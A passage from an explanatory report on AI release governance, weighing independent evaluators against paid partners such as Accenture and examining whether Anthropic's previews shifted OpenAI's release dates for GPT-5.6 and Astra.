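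These evaluators do not sell the model, so they lose little if its release is delayed. Clozapine's exclusive monitor also earned money from delivering the drug. Evaluators could provide much of the scrutiny a developer might want from an exclusive partner, without exposing the partner's customers to the model. However, they see fewer kinds of real use than a company with a million customers, and the right to publish a warning gives them less influence than the power to stop a launch would.

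Some resident evaluators are less independent than others. In September Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay at least $1 billion over five years. Constantin points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It would be awkward for Accenture to recommend delaying a model that its staff wanted to use. Anthropic wrote that the money should come from governments or a common fund, but that neither existed yet.

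### Effects on rivals' release dates

There is some evidence that Glasswing influenced OpenAI. Two days after Anthropic announced it, Axios reported that OpenAI was preparing a cybersecurity product for selected partners. But OpenAI had started its Trusted Access pilot in February, according to Claw Times, a minor website that relayed the Axios report. Glasswing may have sped up OpenAI's plans or changed how it presented them, but OpenAI already had the idea of vetting defenders.

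OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol 17 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. The newsletter writer ndurner, in *GPT 5.6 release*, calls it an interim response to Fable 5. OpenAI could not have developed a frontier model in 17 days, but it could have moved a launch date. The gaps between OpenAI's main releases varied widely before the previews. GPT-5.1 came about 90 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 came 29 days after GPT-5.1 (DrMBL, *GPT-5.6 Release Preview*). Astra came 56 days after the general release of GPT-5.6, well within the earlier range.

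OpenAI delayed two releases, but apparently not because of a rival's preview. The government's request postponed the general release of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks, and OpenAI's own test results delayed Astra. Its competitors apparently did not wait, since Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra came out. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases.

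The dates therefore show no clear effect of the previews on how fast rivals released models. A small effect could easily go unnoticed among so few releases, because a developer may move a launch by a week for many reasons. A company that feels rushed may also skip some tests to keep its launch date, which would not show up in the dates.
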